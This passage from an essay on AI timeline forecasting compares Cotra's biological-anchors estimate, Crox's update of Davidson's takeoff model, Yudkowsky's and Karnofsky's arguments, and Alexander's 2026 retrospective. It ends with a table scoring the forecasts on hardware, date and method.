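Over five years, a gain of 30% a year makes training about four times as efficient, while tripling every year makes it 243 times as efficient. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, which would give a factor of 13. She then slowed the rate, because researchers can improve directly on a narrow test but not on a transformative system that nobody has built. The argument was sensible, but judging by Epoch AI's rate, which is uncertain, it moved her estimate in the wrong direction.

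Alexander drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had updated a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson's model, which accounts for AI's ability to speed up AI research, originally gave 2040 as the date for systems able to do all the work in the economy. In *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox raised the growth in effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12 times, and reduced the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP.

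| Inputs changed | Date of full automation |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 2040 |
| Growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's scenarios, which also allow for growth to slow later, have a mean of 2030. Alexander says that putting Epoch's numbers into the model gives this date, but the growth rates alone would have moved it only to 2034. The rest of the shift comes from Crox's lower compute requirement. He based that requirement on his own estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which he admitted was hard to support with data. So the later figures correct Cotra's growth rates but don't confirm any estimate of how much compute transformative AI needs.

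Under this formula, such forecasts are sensitive to growth. Alexander puts the distance to be covered at twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 30 years if growth is 2.5 times a year and 11 years if it is 12 times. If the estimated requirement is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by about seven and a half years at the slower rate and by less than three at the faster one. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised Cotra for using single values instead of ranges for the halving times of price and algorithms. With a realistic range for g, her model would have given early dates a higher probability.

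### Can the brain tell us the date at all?

Yudkowsky thought that correcting the inputs would not fix the method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the resources a machine needs depend on how it works and how well its designers understand the problem. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought it was no more reasonable to assume that a machine would need as much computation as a brain. He expected people to learn how much it would need only when they nearly knew how to build it.

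He also expected researchers to discover cheaper methods before they could afford the expensive one, so an estimate based on current methods would tend to put the date too late. He offered few dates himself, so his alternative is hard to score.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful. He argued that her estimate limits how late transformative AI is likely to be. If a wasteful method will probably become affordable by the 2050s, somebody should succeed by then, with either that method or a better one. The argument does not assume that today's methods will be the ones that succeed.

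Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. He argued that if better methods are likely to arrive first, the middle of the forecast should be earlier, and that if our ignorance instead makes AI need far more computation than biology did, the estimate isn't an upper bound either. Household robots show how the second problem can arise, because they still lack training data long after the hardware arrived. A forecaster can allow for missing data by raising the amount of computation required, but the date then depends on a guess about data instead of on the brain.

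In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander replied that Cotra's choice of anchors had mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date as the full average. He is right about the average, but lengthening the horizon from one second to one year adds 7.5 orders of magnitude to the compute required, which takes 19 years to reach at the slower growth rate and seven at the faster one.

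Alexander also rules out a horizon of seconds, because AI systems are not yet transformative even though they already complete tasks that take people hours. But this confuses the length of the tasks a trained system can do with Cotra's horizon, which concerns the length of a training example. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next fragment of text, yet they can do work that takes people hours. This supports her 2022 view that short-horizon training may achieve a lot.

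On the main question, Alexander thinks each side was partly right. The new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, and progress has continued to come from larger training runs and better algorithms. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and Alexander now thinks deep learning is succeeding quickly. The objection that nobody knows in advance how much compute is required still stands, because no one has yet built the system for which Cotra estimated it.

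### Price, date and method

The forecasts look quite different when each part gets its own score.

| Forecast | Hardware | Milestone date | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hsu, Go by 2017 | probably too optimistic | right | wrong |
| Kurzweil, chess champion by 1998 | no separate forecast | right, one year late | right |
| Kurzweil, brain-speed computer by 2019, human-level AI by 2029 | too optimistic, by about 100 times | open | partly right |
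| Cotra, transformative AI by 2052 (median) | close so far | open; she later moved it to 2040 | right so far |

Hsu's record for Go shows why a forecast's date and method need separate scores. His date alone would wrongly suggest that he knew how much computing Go required. Cotra, by contrast, was right about the method and the price of computing, but her median now appears too late.

There are also fewer independent forecasts than models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model and GATE, a later one from Epoch AI, both take their compute requirement from Cotra's method. Crox then adjusted Davidson's model, and Alexander relied on Crox. An error in Cotra's method could therefore affect all of these forecasts. Kurzweil and Moravec estimated the brain's computing power separately but used the same forecasting method, extending a price trend until it reached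 their figure.

Apart from Moravec's, only two of these milestone dates have passed, and both forecasts were right. If each had an even chance of being right, both would be right by luck a quarter of the time. People are also more likely to remember a forecast that came true. Both forecasts were about board games, where everyone agrees on who won, and the expected method succeeded in only one of them.
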